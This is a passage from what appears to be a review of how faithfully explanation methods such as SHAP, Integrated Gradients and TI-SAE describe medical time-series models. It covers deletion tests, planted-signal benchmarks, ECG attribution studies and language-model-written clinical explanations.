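| Method | Transformer | Pretrained transformer | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
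|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| Temporal saliency rescaling | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.071 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| Dynamask | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| Random ranking | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

TI-SAE ranked first on four of the five models. Yeo and colleagues attribute its failure on the fifth, STraTS, to the way that model averages representations between layers, which blurs the differences between variables. Replacing the averaging with a more common design raised TI-SAE's score on the task of predicting death in MIMIC-III from 0.015 to 0.044, still slightly below temporal saliency rescaling, which scored 0.050.

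Which method leads depends on how the test removes a reading. When Yeo and colleagues deleted readings, TI-SAE led on only two models, and Dynamask scored 0.252 on STraTS, far above every other method. When they replaced readings with the population median, TI-SAE led on one model and Integrated Gradients on three. Integrated Gradients had also used the median as its baseline, so this test removed evidence the same way the method did.

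TI-SAE also had the advantage of a selector trained on many records to find evidence whose removal changes the prediction, which is close to what a deletion test measures. Integrated Gradients involves no such training. Without the selector, ranking the dictionary's patterns by their activity scored 0.037 on the first transformer instead of 0.086. But the selector doesn't explain the whole result. For predicting death in MIMIC-III, applying the same training objective directly to the transformer's internal vectors scored 0.038, compared with 0.149 for the full method.

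An ordinary sparse autoencoder without time windows scored 0.155 on that task after Yeo and colleagues gave it a modified selector and information about the variables. TI-SAE's special structure is therefore unnecessary for a good deletion score. The structure is meant to make the patterns readable, and part of it lowers the score. Dropping the rule that favours a single organ system raised the score from 0.149 to 0.184, but the share of patterns with at least two variables from the same organ system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%. Removing the time windows barely changed the score, at 0.145, but patterns were then active almost evenly throughout the stay. The limit on variables improved both the score and readability. Without it, the score fell to 0.061 and each pattern involved 22 to 37 variables.

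### Are the patterns clinical concepts?

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, named each pattern based on its top three variables, its association with death and example episodes. For instance, "Vasopressor-Dependent Hyperlactatemia" combines slow refilling of the small blood vessels, high lactate and use of a drug that raises blood pressure. The odds of death were 6.63 times as high when this pattern was active.

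Some combinations make less sense. "Severe Metabolic Acidosis" includes an intermediate-acting insulin, perhaps because patients with diabetes are more often acidotic. "Sustained Hemodynamic Stability" gives weight to a blood marker of heart failure that nobody measured in any of the selected example episodes.

Four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years' experience, rated 30 of the labels from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, and no label received a 1. Agreement between raters was only fair. Six labels received a 2 from at least one rater, often because the label was too specific. "Cardiogenic Shock", for example, names a cause of shock that the three variables could not distinguish from other causes. The clinicians saw the same kind of information as the language model, so their ratings show that the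 labels fit the examples, but not that the predictive model uses the concepts as a doctor would.

A second check compared the highest-scoring readings with those that count as abnormal on SOFA, a standard score of organ failure. TI-SAE had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.61 and was the best method on just one of the five models.

The dictionary is partly reproducible. When Yeo and colleagues repeated the procedure with different random seeds and paired up similar patterns, 77% of the pairs shared at least two of their top three variables. Some of this overlap is expected because the patterns were paired by their variables. The activity of paired patterns across patients had a correlation of only 0.41, so two patterns that would be given the same name may be active in rather different patients. The variables also overlapped across model types, but there was little agreement between the selectors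 on which patterns mattered. The groupings seem to come largely from the data, but how much each one matters depends on the model.

### Named waves, age and sex

Explanations of ECG models can use the parts of a heartbeat that cardiologists already name. Menadjiev and colleagues divide a heartbeat into the P wave, the QRS complex, the T wave and the background, and describe each region by a few features, such as its average level and the height of its peak. GRAIL scores the regions and their features with Owen values, a two-level version of Shapley values. It divides the prediction among the regions and then divides each region's share among its features, so the scores of a region's features always add up to the region's score.

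The same calculation can include age and sex, which a heatmap on the trace cannot show. In 40 cases from a model that detects left ventricular hypertrophy, age had an average effect of 1.66 on the model's score, compared with 1.43 for the QRS complex, and it ranked above every part of the ECG in 62.5% of cases. Sex had an effect of only 0.24. In a separate check, changing age alone to a typical value moved the score by 1.15 on average. A heatmap of this model could therefore highlight a tall QRS complex without showing a cardiologist that the patient's age had affected the score more.

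The evidence that GRAIL's scores are faithful is mixed, because GRAIL led on ECGs only with realistic replacements. With the cruder replacement, eight of the 12 competing methods, including KernelSHAP, did better.

A fixed template turns the scores into a sentence. For one premature ventricular beat, an early beat that starts in the ventricles, the main reason given is "the QRS complex's elevated baseline/ST level", which was 4.9 standard deviations from normal. The QRS complex is the right region, and it ranked first in 31 of 40 such beats. But cardiologists recognise these beats largely by a wide QRS complex. The feature list in this example had no entry for width, so the sentence could not have mentioned it even if the network had relied on it.

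In the same sentence, the unexplained share of the decision is given as 0%. GRAIL reaches 0% by adding an item to each region for whatever the named features do not reproduce. The total is then complete, but some of it has no clinical meaning. On engine-sensor data, only 18% of the credit went to named features under the default settings. Menadjiev and colleagues have not yet tested whether the explanations help clinicians.

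### Text from a language model

A reader can trace each statement in a template-based explanation back to a score, because only the template's blanks are filled in. A language model writes more naturally and can add medical knowledge, but this makes it harder to tell where a statement came from.

Yeo and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to explain predictions of death for 50 patients. They gave it the predicted risk, the complete table of measurements, and either the 75 readings that Integrated Gradients ranked highest or the top five TI-SAE concepts with their labels. They instructed it to use only the evidence from the explanation method. The four clinicians and a second language model, GPT-4o, then compared the two texts for each patient.

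| What the judges compared | Judge | TI-SAE text preferred | Integrated Gradients text preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of clinical concepts | Clinicians (majority) | 39 | 4 | 7 |
| Value for deciding what to do next | Clinicians (majority) | 23 | 9 | 18 |
| Match between text and supplied evidence | Clinicians (majority) | 4 | 4 | 42 |
| Use of clinical concepts | GPT-4o | 33 | 15 | 2 |
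| The same, with TI-SAE's labels and descriptions removed | GPT-4o | 24 | 23 | 3 |
| The same, with labels, after a language model had grouped the Integrated Gradients readings into concepts | GPT-4o | 11 | 39 | 0 |

TI-SAE's clear lead in the use of concepts almost disappeared without the labels. The result reversed when a language model first summarised the Integrated Gradients readings as concepts for each patient. Much of what the judges preferred was therefore wording from a language model, which can supply such wording for any list of readings. The clinicians also agreed poorly about individual patients. When they judged the match with the evidence, one clinician called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie and another called none a tie.

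That comparison is the closest the study comes to a test of faithfulness, but it checks only whether the text matches the supplied scores. A text can report the scores accurately even if they misrepresent the model. A text may also fail to match the scores. One text, based on the model's attention weights, describes a temperature of 36.06 °C at hour 47 of a 48-hour record as a sign of "early hypothermia".

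A language model can write fluent text to accompany almost any attribution because a sick patient's record supports many explanations. One patient in the study had a predicted risk of death of 1.6% despite severe liver injury, with a liver enzyme above 10,000 units per litre. Both texts explained the low risk by normal consciousness and adequate urine output. If the model had predicted a high risk, the liver results in the same table would have explained it just as convincingly. Arends and colleagues found that different families of attribution methods produced weakly correlated maps for the same ECG and model, so a language model could write a different, equally fluent explanation from each.

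People can also write plausible explanations for predictions a model did not make. The opening figure of the GRAIL paper shows one heartbeat and its scores. According to the caption, the model correctly predicted no hypertrophy, mainly because of the QRS complex, although the patient's age suggested otherwise. According to the main text, the model predicted hypertrophy despite a normal QRS complex, because the voltage threshold is lower at age 68. Both explanations are medically reasonable, but they describe opposite predictions.

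Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can use its medical knowledge to write a good explanation from any source, and that they did not measure how far their concepts prevent this. Researchers could test this by giving the language model randomly chosen readings, or another patient's top concepts, and seeing whether clinicians notice. They could also train a predictive model without lactate and check whether the explanations still give lactate as a reason.

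## How many published studies evaluated their explanations

Many published studies do not test their explanations. The most detailed count is in *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* (Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues, 2024), which searched four databases up to August 2023 and found 213 papers that applied an explanation method to heart data, including scans and patient records as well as ECGs. Of these, 92 (43%) did not evaluate the explanations. Another 79 (37%) compared them with earlier publications, 27 (13%, though the review's text gives 11%) used a quantitative check, and 23 (11%) asked clinicians to assess them. A few papers used more than one of these methods.

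That makes 121 papers, or 57%, with some form of evaluation. If comparison with earlier publications doesn't count, only 47 papers remain, or 22%.

### How demanding the checks were

Comparing an explanation with the literature tests its plausibility, and the test is easy to pass. Only one of the evaluated papers had an explanation that disagreed with what it was checked against. That paper applied Grad-CAM to the ECGs of people with congenital long QT syndrome, an inherited disorder of the heart's electrical recovery. The maps highlighted the QRS complex, which nobody had previously reported as a sign of the condition.

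Salih and colleagues suggest that explanations often match the literature because conditions such as heart failure have many known risk factors, so two explanations can differ and still both match. Suppose a model has 20 inputs, 12 of which are known risk factors. Five inputs picked at random will include at least three known risk factors about 70% of the time, and at least one 99.6% of the time. Researchers can also choose which publications to cite, and may overlook those that don't match the explanation.

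The 27 papers with quantitative checks measured very different things. Judging by the review's short descriptions, five removed, hid or shuffled inputs, and one checked whether the explanation depended on the model or only on the data. One of the five, an ECG study, used occlusion both to produce the explanation and to check it. Another paper compared SHAP scores with the coefficients of a separate logistic regression. Those coefficients describe a different model, so they can't show what the model being explained relied on.

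Among the 23 papers that asked clinicians about their explanations, the explanations fully matched the experts' expectations in 11 and partly matched them in 12. Eleven of the 23 papers did not report how many experts took part, and four relied on a single expert. The largest panel had 13 members. Only three papers gave the experts' years of experience.

Salih and colleagues single out one study of optical pulse sensor signals as a sound example of evaluation. It compared three explanation methods with experts' markings, using two measures of overlap. This is more careful than showing a few heatmaps, but it measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

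### The share that concerns time series

Di Martino and Delmastro reviewed 71 papers from 2017 to 2021 on tabular and time-series health data, over 90% of them from the last two years. They separately listed the papers that did not assess their explanations. The other 42 (59%) assessed them in some way, but only 11 of the 42 used time series. Four of those 11 studied patient records over time, two studied ECGs, two studied body movement, one studied pulse signals, one studied EEG, and one covered both heartbeats and repeated blood tests. Time-series papers therefore make up about a quarter of the papers that assessed their explanations, but these counts don't show what proportion of all time-series papers did so.

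The 42 papers with some assessment of their explanations fall into three groups. In 18, the researchers checked whether the explanations made clinical sense, using experts or the literature. In 15, all on tabular data, they measured agreement between different models or explanation methods. In the other nine, they assessed the quality of the explanations more formally, with numerical measures or clinicians' ratings. Agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness, because methods can share the same fault. The share of papers with some assessment falls from 59% to 38% without the agreement group, and to 13% if only the nine formal assessments count.

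Some papers had better evidence than their group suggests. DeepAISE, a model that predicts sepsis, is in the clinical group because its most important inputs matched known risk factors. Its developers also tested faithfulness by replacing those inputs with random or missing values and measuring how much the model's performance fell. The totals do not show this second test.

### Why the percentages cannot be combined

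A more recent review gives a higher figure. *A Review of Explainable Semi-Supervised Methods in Multivariate Time Series Analysis* (Wichrowski, Ostrowski and colleagues, 2026) covers 54 papers on methods that learn from partly labelled data, in medicine, engineering and other fields. Nearly 70% of the papers reported some validation of the explanations, but Wichrowski and colleagues call this validation typically indirect, qualitative or limited in scope.

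The review lists 15 inherently interpretable methods, of which one had direct validation, ten had indirect validation and four had none. The share with validation is 73% if indirect evidence counts and 7% if it doesn't. The one directly validated method predicts the energy use of buildings. Indirect evidence includes looking at learned shapelets by eye, and sometimes only the accuracy of the model's predictions. The review treats accuracy inconsistently, as indirect validation for one method and as no validation for two others. Accurate predictions are not evidence of a good explanation, since an opaque network can make them too.

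Prakash, Belkacem and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in machine and deep learning for ECG beat classification*, found that about 86% of deep-learning ECG studies reported only predictive performance, with no interpretation of the model. This figure can't be compared with the 43% from cardiology, because Salih and colleagues included only papers that had used an explanation method.

By contrast, *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts* (Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues, 2025) included only papers that had asked medical professionals to evaluate the explanations. From 4,044 screened records, the review kept 42 medical papers published from 2018 to 2023. It therefore can't show how common such evaluations are, but it describes how researchers carry them out. Few papers tested whether their results were statistically significant, and many assessed one explanation method without comparing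 it with anything else. Babakov and colleagues warn that this leads to overly optimistic conclusions.

| Review | Papers included | What counted as evaluation | Share evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salih and colleagues | 213 on the heart, all with an explanation method | Comparison with the literature, a quantitative check or clinicians' judgement | 57% |
| Di Martino and Delmastro | 71 on tabular or time-series health data, all with an explanation method | Clinical sense, agreement between models or methods, or a formal quality assessment | 59% |
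| Wichrowski and colleagues | 54 on partly labelled time series, in any field | Direct or indirect validation, sometimes only accuracy | Nearly 70% |
| Babakov and colleagues | 42 medical papers, all with an evaluation by professionals | Evaluation by medical professionals | All, by selection |
| Prakash and colleagues | Deep-learning studies of heartbeats, with or without an explanation | Not counted | Not given; about 86% offered no explanation |

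An average of the three percentages in the table would have no clear meaning. The reviews also overlap. The first two both include the pulse-sensor study, for example, so adding the totals would count it twice. The later review covers other fields and accepts weaker evidence, so the rise from 57% to nearly 70% doesn't show that researchers have become more careful since 2023.

*Addressing Explainability, Transparency and Interpretability Requirements of AI Models for ECG Analysis* (2025), a review presented at a cardiology computing conference, reports that 42% of the papers it covered addressed human oversight and 18% adjusted the model's outputs after feedback from experts. Neither percentage measures how many studies tested their explanations, since a team can do both without testing any.

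### Which methods are most common

The choice of explanation method depends heavily on the type of data. Of the 42 papers assessed in Di Martino and Delmastro's review, 26 of the 31 on tabular data used SHAP, but only one of the 11 on time series did. Five of those 11 used attention, and the other six used gradient or relevance methods, one of them alongside SHAP. Much of this difference comes from the type of model. Researchers usually model tabular data with ensembles of decision trees, for which SHAP has a fast, exact version. Those who use recurrent networks often add attention, and those who use convolutional networks mostly choose Grad-CAM or LRP.

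The cardiology papers follow a similar pattern. The tables in the review by Salih and colleagues list the three most popular methods this often for the two most common types of data:

| Method | Patient records | ECGs |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 39 | 20 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 24 |
| LIME | 3 | 6 |

"Patient records" here includes laboratory tests, questionnaires and other data that may have no order in time. The ECG column combines models that read the raw trace with models that use measurements taken from it, such as one that estimates the age of the heart from ECG features. SHAP scores for a dozen named measurements are much easier to check than scores for thousands of voltages, so the popularity of SHAP in ECG research does not necessarily mean that it works well on waveforms.

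*Exploring the Applications of Explainability in Wearable Data Analytics* (Abdelaal, Aupetit and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 25 papers published from 2018 to 2022 and found that researchers seldom evaluated their explanations with users. They usually presented the explanations as graphs or simple reports. Post-hoc methods were the most common, and SHAP was a prominent choice, which the reviewers attribute to its adaptability.

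Explanation methods do not seem to become popular because of evidence that they work. Salih and colleagues attribute the success of SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM partly to free software and easily read results. Di Martino and Delmastro prefer SHAP to LIME because it has a firmer mathematical basis, works with any model, and can explain both single predictions and a model's general behaviour. These are good reasons to try SHAP, but none of them comes from testing it on medical sequences. Of the about 65 papers in the cardiology review that used SHAP, only eight (about 12%) checked the explanations with clinicians or a quantitative measure, compared with 22% of all the papers in the review.

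The timing also supports this. The cardiology review covers studies only up to 2023. The comparisons of 12 and 13 attribution methods on ECGs date from 2026, as do the deletion tests on intensive-care records in which TimeSHAP barely beat a random ranking. SHAP and Grad-CAM were already standard by then. Attention was no less popular after Jain and Wallace criticized it, and four of the five time-series papers that used it appeared after their criticism, in 2020 or 2021.

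### Guidelines and regulation

Researchers have proposed guidelines to make evaluations more consistent. Salih and colleagues describe one by Jin and colleagues, under which an explanation should be understandable, clinically relevant, truthful, informatively plausible and quick to compute. Truthfulness and plausibility are separate requirements, so a heatmap would not pass just because it looks right to a cardiologist. Another guideline, INTRPRT, was developed from a review of 68 studies of medical images. Under it, designers should decide who will use the explanation, involve enough of those users in building and assessing the system, and report how they evaluated it.

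Better reporting would also make published evaluations easier to judge. Babakov and colleagues found that papers often leave out what the clinicians saw on the screen, where the study took place and whether the participants were paid. The first omission matters most because, if clinicians saw the correct diagnosis next to a heatmap, a high rating might reflect the diagnosis rather than the heatmap.

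Medical-device regulation focuses on how well a device performs, and good performance does not guarantee a faithful explanation. *Advances in the Interpretation of the Electrocardiogram by Artificial Intelligence* describes the two main routes to approval for ECG software, through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States and the Medical Device Regulation in Europe. Manufacturers of high-risk systems increasingly need evidence from prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time, that the software improves clinical work, patients' health or costs.

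Retraining a model can also alter its explanations even when its predictions stay nearly the same, as the experiments with attention in text models showed. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can get planned changes to an AI device authorised in advance and then make them without a new application. A manufacturer that monitored only accuracy after such an update could miss a change in the heatmaps that doctors see.

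## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

Researchers can test an explanation without asking a doctor. They can compare heatmaps before and after retraining the model, delete parts of the input, replace the model's weights with random numbers, or hide a known signal in artificial data and check whether the explanation highlights it. These tests measure different things, so a method can rank first on one and fail another.

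### The measures, with a worked example

Suppose a network gives an ECG a 0.90 probability of a heart attack, and an explanation divides the credit for that prediction among four parts of the heartbeat. The table shows the explanation's scores for this network, for a second network trained on the same data from a different random start, and for the first network with its weights replaced by random numbers.

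| Part of the heartbeat | First network | Retrained network | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST segment | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| T wave | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| P wave | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| QRS complex | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Comprehensiveness is how far the prediction falls without the top-ranked inputs, and sufficiency is how far it falls when nothing else remains:

$$\text{Comp} = p(x) - p(x_{\setminus T}), \qquad \text{Suff} = p(x) - p(x_T)$$

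Here $T$ is the set of top-ranked inputs, $x_{\setminus T}$ is the recording without them, and $x_T$ is the recording with only them. Suppose the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30 without the ST segment, and to 0.80 with the ST segment alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency 0.10. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Fan and colleagues combine the two as $\text{Comp} \times (1 - \text{Suff})$, which is 0.54 here.

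The degradation score compares two orders of deletion. If $p_i^{\text{most}}$ is the probability after deleting the $i$ highest-ranked inputs, and $p_i^{\text{least}}$ the probability after deleting the $i$ lowest-ranked, then

$$DS = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(p_i^{\text{least}} - p_i^{\text{most}}\big)$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and an uninformative ranking scores about zero. Suppose deleting the ST segment and then the T wave gives probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, while deleting the QRS complex and then the P wave gives 0.85 and 0.83. The two sequences differ by 0.55 after the first deletion and 0.63 after the second, so the score is the average, 0.59.

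Agreement across retrained models is the average correlation $\rho$ between the maps $A_1, \dots, A_n$ that one method produces for $n$ networks:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho(A_i, A_j)$$

In the table, the first two networks' scores have a correlation of 0.94. Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the method is flawed, because two equally accurate networks can rely on different evidence.

The randomisation test uses the same correlation to compare the trained network's map with the map produced after its weights are randomised. Here the correlation is −0.08, close enough to zero to pass. A pass shows that the map depends on the weights, but not that it describes their effect correctly.

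Recovery of planted signals requires artificial data. If researchers generated heartbeats in which only the ST segment differed between sick and healthy, the explanation in the table would place 60% of its credit correctly. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, a software package for such tests, includes this share under the name "relevance mass accuracy". More often, researchers treat the map as a search for the planted samples. Precision is the share of highlighted samples that belong to the signal, and recall is the share of the signal that the map highlights. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR) summarises both across all thresholds. A random map has an area roughly equal to $\pi$, the share of the series that the signal fills, so Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, rescale it:

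$$\text{AUC-PR}' = \frac{\text{AUC-PR} - \pi}{1 - \pi}$$

If the signal fills 40% of a series, an area of 0.70 becomes 0.50 and a random map scores about zero.

Most explanation methods can rank first on at least one of the many available measures. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (Löffler, Lai and colleagues, 2022) compared nine explanation methods for time series on six measures and found that none was consistently best.

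### How replacement values distort deletion tests

The value that replaces a deleted reading can change the prediction by itself. *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) describes early experiments in which a classifier's probability fell from 1 to 0 after minimal changes, whether or not the altered values mattered. The altered series no longer resembled the training data. In the worked example, such a replacement would give every ranking, even a random one, a comprehensiveness of 0.90. The degradation score would be zero, because deleting readings in either order would lower the predicted probability equally fast.

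Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, found much the same problem on ten datasets, including heartbeat data. They altered the time points that each method ranked highest and measured how much accuracy fell. The table shows the results for a small convolutional network. "Inverse" subtracts each value from a maximum, and "mean" replaces a short stretch with its average.

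| Ranking | Zero | Inverse | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| LRP | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Plain gradient | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Random | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

LRP did worse than a random ranking with the inverse replacement, but four times as well with the mean. Schlegel and colleagues also warn that a model trained to detect anomalies may treat a zero as an anomaly.

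Šimić and colleagues tested 23 ways of replacing deleted inputs, using 12 attribution methods and five types of network. No replacement or attribution method was best in every case, and the right replacement depended on both the data and what the network had learned. They recommend using several replacements, weighted by how well each suits the model and dataset. They also give the first few deletions more weight than a plain degradation score does, because those deletions test the inputs the explanation ranks as most and least important.

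Another remedy is to train the model on inputs altered in the same way as those in the test. According to Šimić and colleagues, Turbé and colleagues added noise to their training data and later used the same noise for deletion. A hospital cannot use this method to check a model it has bought, because it would have to retrain the model.

In *Visual Explanations and Perturbation-Based Fidelity Metrics for Feature-Based Models* (2024), Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa proposed altering heartbeats around a typical beat of the same or the opposite class, instead of using a fixed value. They prefer this partly because it separates the explanation methods more clearly, but a test can do that and still rank the methods wrongly. Their 5,000 heartbeats came from a single patient, so the typical beats were much closer to each recording than they would be across a population.

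Realistic replacements raise a further problem because they require a generator, and the choice of replacement can change which method scores best. Menadjiev and colleagues' method beat all 12 competitors on each of six datasets when the replacements came from their own generator. With a cruder replacement, it no longer led on ECGs.

### The same map can pass for one diagnosis and fail for another

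A faithful explanation can fail a deletion test when the model relies on the absence of a feature. Suppose a network detects atrial fibrillation by the absence of a P wave, and a faithful map highlights the stretch before the QRS complex. Flattening that stretch in a normal ECG removes the P wave and changes the prediction. In an ECG with atrial fibrillation, flattening it has almost no effect because there is no P wave to remove. The map therefore passes the test only on the normal ECG, even though it is equally faithful in both cases.

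*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, an earlier paper from the same group as Baer and colleagues, measured such differences on four standard datasets, none of them medical. On FordA, a set of engine recordings, occlusion had a degradation score of 0.205 for one network when the test used zeros. To account for uneven results, the paper subtracts half the difference between the two classes:

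$$DS_c = \overline{DS} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,|DS_1 - DS_0|$$

Occlusion's score fell from 0.205 to −0.001 after adjustment, so the original score was an average of about 0.41 for one class and about zero for the other. Integrated Gradients' score fell from 0.173 to zero in the same way.

The choice of replacement values affected the scores as much as the class did. On Wafer, a set of recordings from chip manufacturing, occlusion scored 0.329 for one network when the test replaced values with a local average and −0.164 when it used random noise. Taken literally, these scores mean that occlusion's ranking was good under the first test and backwards under the second. The paper suggests that a network learns to associate some values with a particular class, so inserting them can strengthen the prediction that the test is meant to weaken.

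In medical datasets, most patients usually don't have the disease, so an average over all patients mainly describes how well the explanations account for negative predictions.

### Planted signals, from 2020 to 2026

Planted signals avoid the need to choose a replacement, since the researchers know where the information is. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) set the pattern for later work in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They generated 70 datasets, most of them tables of 50 variables by 50 time steps filled with random fluctuations. In a block of cells, they added a constant for one class and subtracted it for the other. They then applied ten attribution methods to four types of network and analysed only networks with an accuracy above 95%.

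The methods often found the right time steps but not the right variables, as the maps tended to highlight nearly every variable in a time step that mattered. On an intensive-care chart, such a map might correctly mark three in the morning without showing whether lactate or heart rate was responsible. The type of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of method. For LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network, deleting the top-ranked cells reduced accuracy about as fast as deleting random ones.

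Ismail and colleagues also found that the methods whose top-ranked cells caused the steepest loss of accuracy when deleted usually had the lowest precision and recall. Unrealistic inputs can't explain this, because the researchers replaced the deleted cells with new values drawn from the process that generated the data.

Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, scores time steps and variables separately. It masks one time step at a time and measures how much the whole saliency map changes. Within the time steps that matter, it then masks one variable at a time and multiplies the two results to score each cell. This greatly improved the maps, though the method has to compute a new map for every mask. It also did better than Integrated Gradients alone on all five models in Yeo and colleagues' main deletion test on intensive-care records.

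Šimić and colleagues object that a network may need only part of a planted signal, and that a method shouldn't lose points for leaving out the rest. Ismail and colleagues had noted this possibility themselves. A network's use of only part of the signal can explain low recall, but it explains low precision less easily, since highlighted cells outside the block contained no information about the class.

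Baer and colleagues tested the relation between planted signals and deletion more directly. Each series had 150 time steps of random noise, with one raised level, pulse, wave or rising trend planted at a random position. This signal was twice as strong or twice as long in one class as in the other. They applied the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and occlusion to two types of network.

The maps located the stronger or longer signal better on seven of the eight datasets, but deletion-test scores were higher for the class with the weaker or shorter signal on six. For example, occlusion maps for one network had a rescaled AUC-PR of 0.681 for strong waves and 0.308 for weak ones. With deleted values replaced by zeros, the same maps had degradation scores of 0.231 for strong waves and 0.561 for weak ones. Across individual series, the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18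 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

Part of this conflict may come from the experiment's design. Every training series contained one of the two signals, so a series with its signal deleted belonged to neither class, and the training data did not train the network to give a neutral output for it. The planted answer may also have been too strict, because a network may need only the edges of a raised level, where the level changes, and the maps seemed to focus there.

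In the 2026 paper on software for these tests, Baer also warns that generating the data can introduce an accidental difference between the classes, which the network may use instead of the planted signal. The 2025 experiment may contain such a difference, because Baer and colleagues standardised the series, which shrinks the background noise more when the signal is stronger. For their strong and weak waves, the noise would end up about 18% smaller in the strong class. A network could use that difference anywhere in the series, and a faithful map would then highlight noise outside the planted window.

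Several methods published in 2026 were evaluated with planted tests that suited them. *GroupSegment-SHAP*, which scores groups of variables over segments of time, did well on signals made of such groups and segments, and the paper acknowledges that this may favour the method. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) describes a test for forecasting models that uses data with four channels and 96 time steps. Each channel has a 50% chance of containing a driver of its future values. The paper considers it an advantage that the test needs no deletion, since deletion depends on "protocol judgment calls". But this test also involves a judgment call, because its designers built the data around their own method's structural assumptions.

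Some tests on real recordings resemble planted tests because they assume a correct answer, but nobody planted a signal in the data. *TimeSAE* (2026) counts the QRS complex as the correct answer on arrhythmia ECGs, as Huang and colleagues did for ShapeX, but the network may not rely on that complex.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, instead take the correct answer from the model's behaviour. They start with computer-drawn birds made of parts such as wings and a beak. They trace each bird's outline and record the distance from its centre, which gives a series of up to 1,251 values. To find out how much a wing matters, they remove it from the drawing, convert the outline again and measure the change in the model's output:

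$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

where $S_j$ is the removed part. A bird without wings still has a complete outline, so the series has no artificial gap. Training on drawings with missing parts is meant to keep such birds familiar to the model.

The table shows how well the attribution methods matched these answers. Similarity is the overlap between the two maps, with a maximum of 1. The second measure is the area under a version of the ROC curve, where a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

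| Method | Similarity | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| RISE, which hides many random stretches | 0.522 | 0.709 |
| LIME | 0.442 | 0.646 |
| T-SHAP with sliding windows | 0.424 | 0.490 |
| KernelSHAP on single time steps | 0.007 | 0.500 |

No method came close to the correct answer. KernelSHAP's result is strong evidence against scoring single time steps, although Miró-Nicolau and colleagues note that the small reference set they used to save time may have contributed to that result. The model's F1 score was only 0.63, but they argue that this doesn't matter because the correct answer describes what the model does, whether or not its predictions are right. A more serious limit is that removing one part at a time assigns no importance to repeated evidence, as in the alarm example. A correct answer computed this way therefore suits RISE and other occlusion methods better than SHAP.

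### Twelve methods on ninety ECG networks

The largest test on ECGs is the March 2026 study by Arends and colleagues. They used 873,710 recordings from 192,257 patients at one hospital in Utrecht. For each of nine ECG classes, from normal sinus rhythm to left ventricular hypertrophy, they trained ten convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The networks' average AUROC was above 0.95 for every class. They then applied 12 attribution methods to the 90 networks, using a test set of 1,351 ECGs from 250 patients, and produced more than 1.5 million maps.

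Correlations between methods that compare the recording with a baseline ranged from 0.34 to 0.96, while all correlations between families of methods were low. A researcher who switches from one family to another will therefore usually get a different map of the same ECG. This does not prove that any of the maps is wrong, because sensitivity and contribution are different quantities.

Agreement across retrained networks ranged from 0.29 for Guided Grad-CAM to 0.82 for SmoothGrad, with most methods between 0.41 and 0.65. Even for sinus rhythm, where Arends and colleagues expected only a few parts of the heartbeat to matter, agreement averaged 0.57. Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the networks, but a single network's map is still a poor basis for claiming a new sign of disease, because the sign may be absent from the map of another network trained on the same data.

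To run the randomisation test, Arends and colleagues replaced the weights of one atrial fibrillation network with random values, layer by layer from the output. Every method's map lost most of its resemblance to the original within three steps, about as fast as the network lost its accuracy. Most correlations with the original maps then approached zero, but those for the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not, even once every layer was random.

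If part of SmoothGrad's map remains when the network has learned nothing, part of its high agreement across networks (0.82) probably comes from something all the networks share, such as the arrangement of their layers or the shape of the ECG. How much is uncertain, because the randomisation test covered only one network.

The deletion test replaced the top-ranked 1% of values with interpolations from their neighbours plus random noise, and repeated this until it had altered 30% of the data.

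| Ranking used for deletion | AUROC after altering 30% of the data |
|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | About 0.50 |
| DeepLiftSHAP, gradient times input, plain gradient | About 0.65 |
| Most other methods | About 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 |

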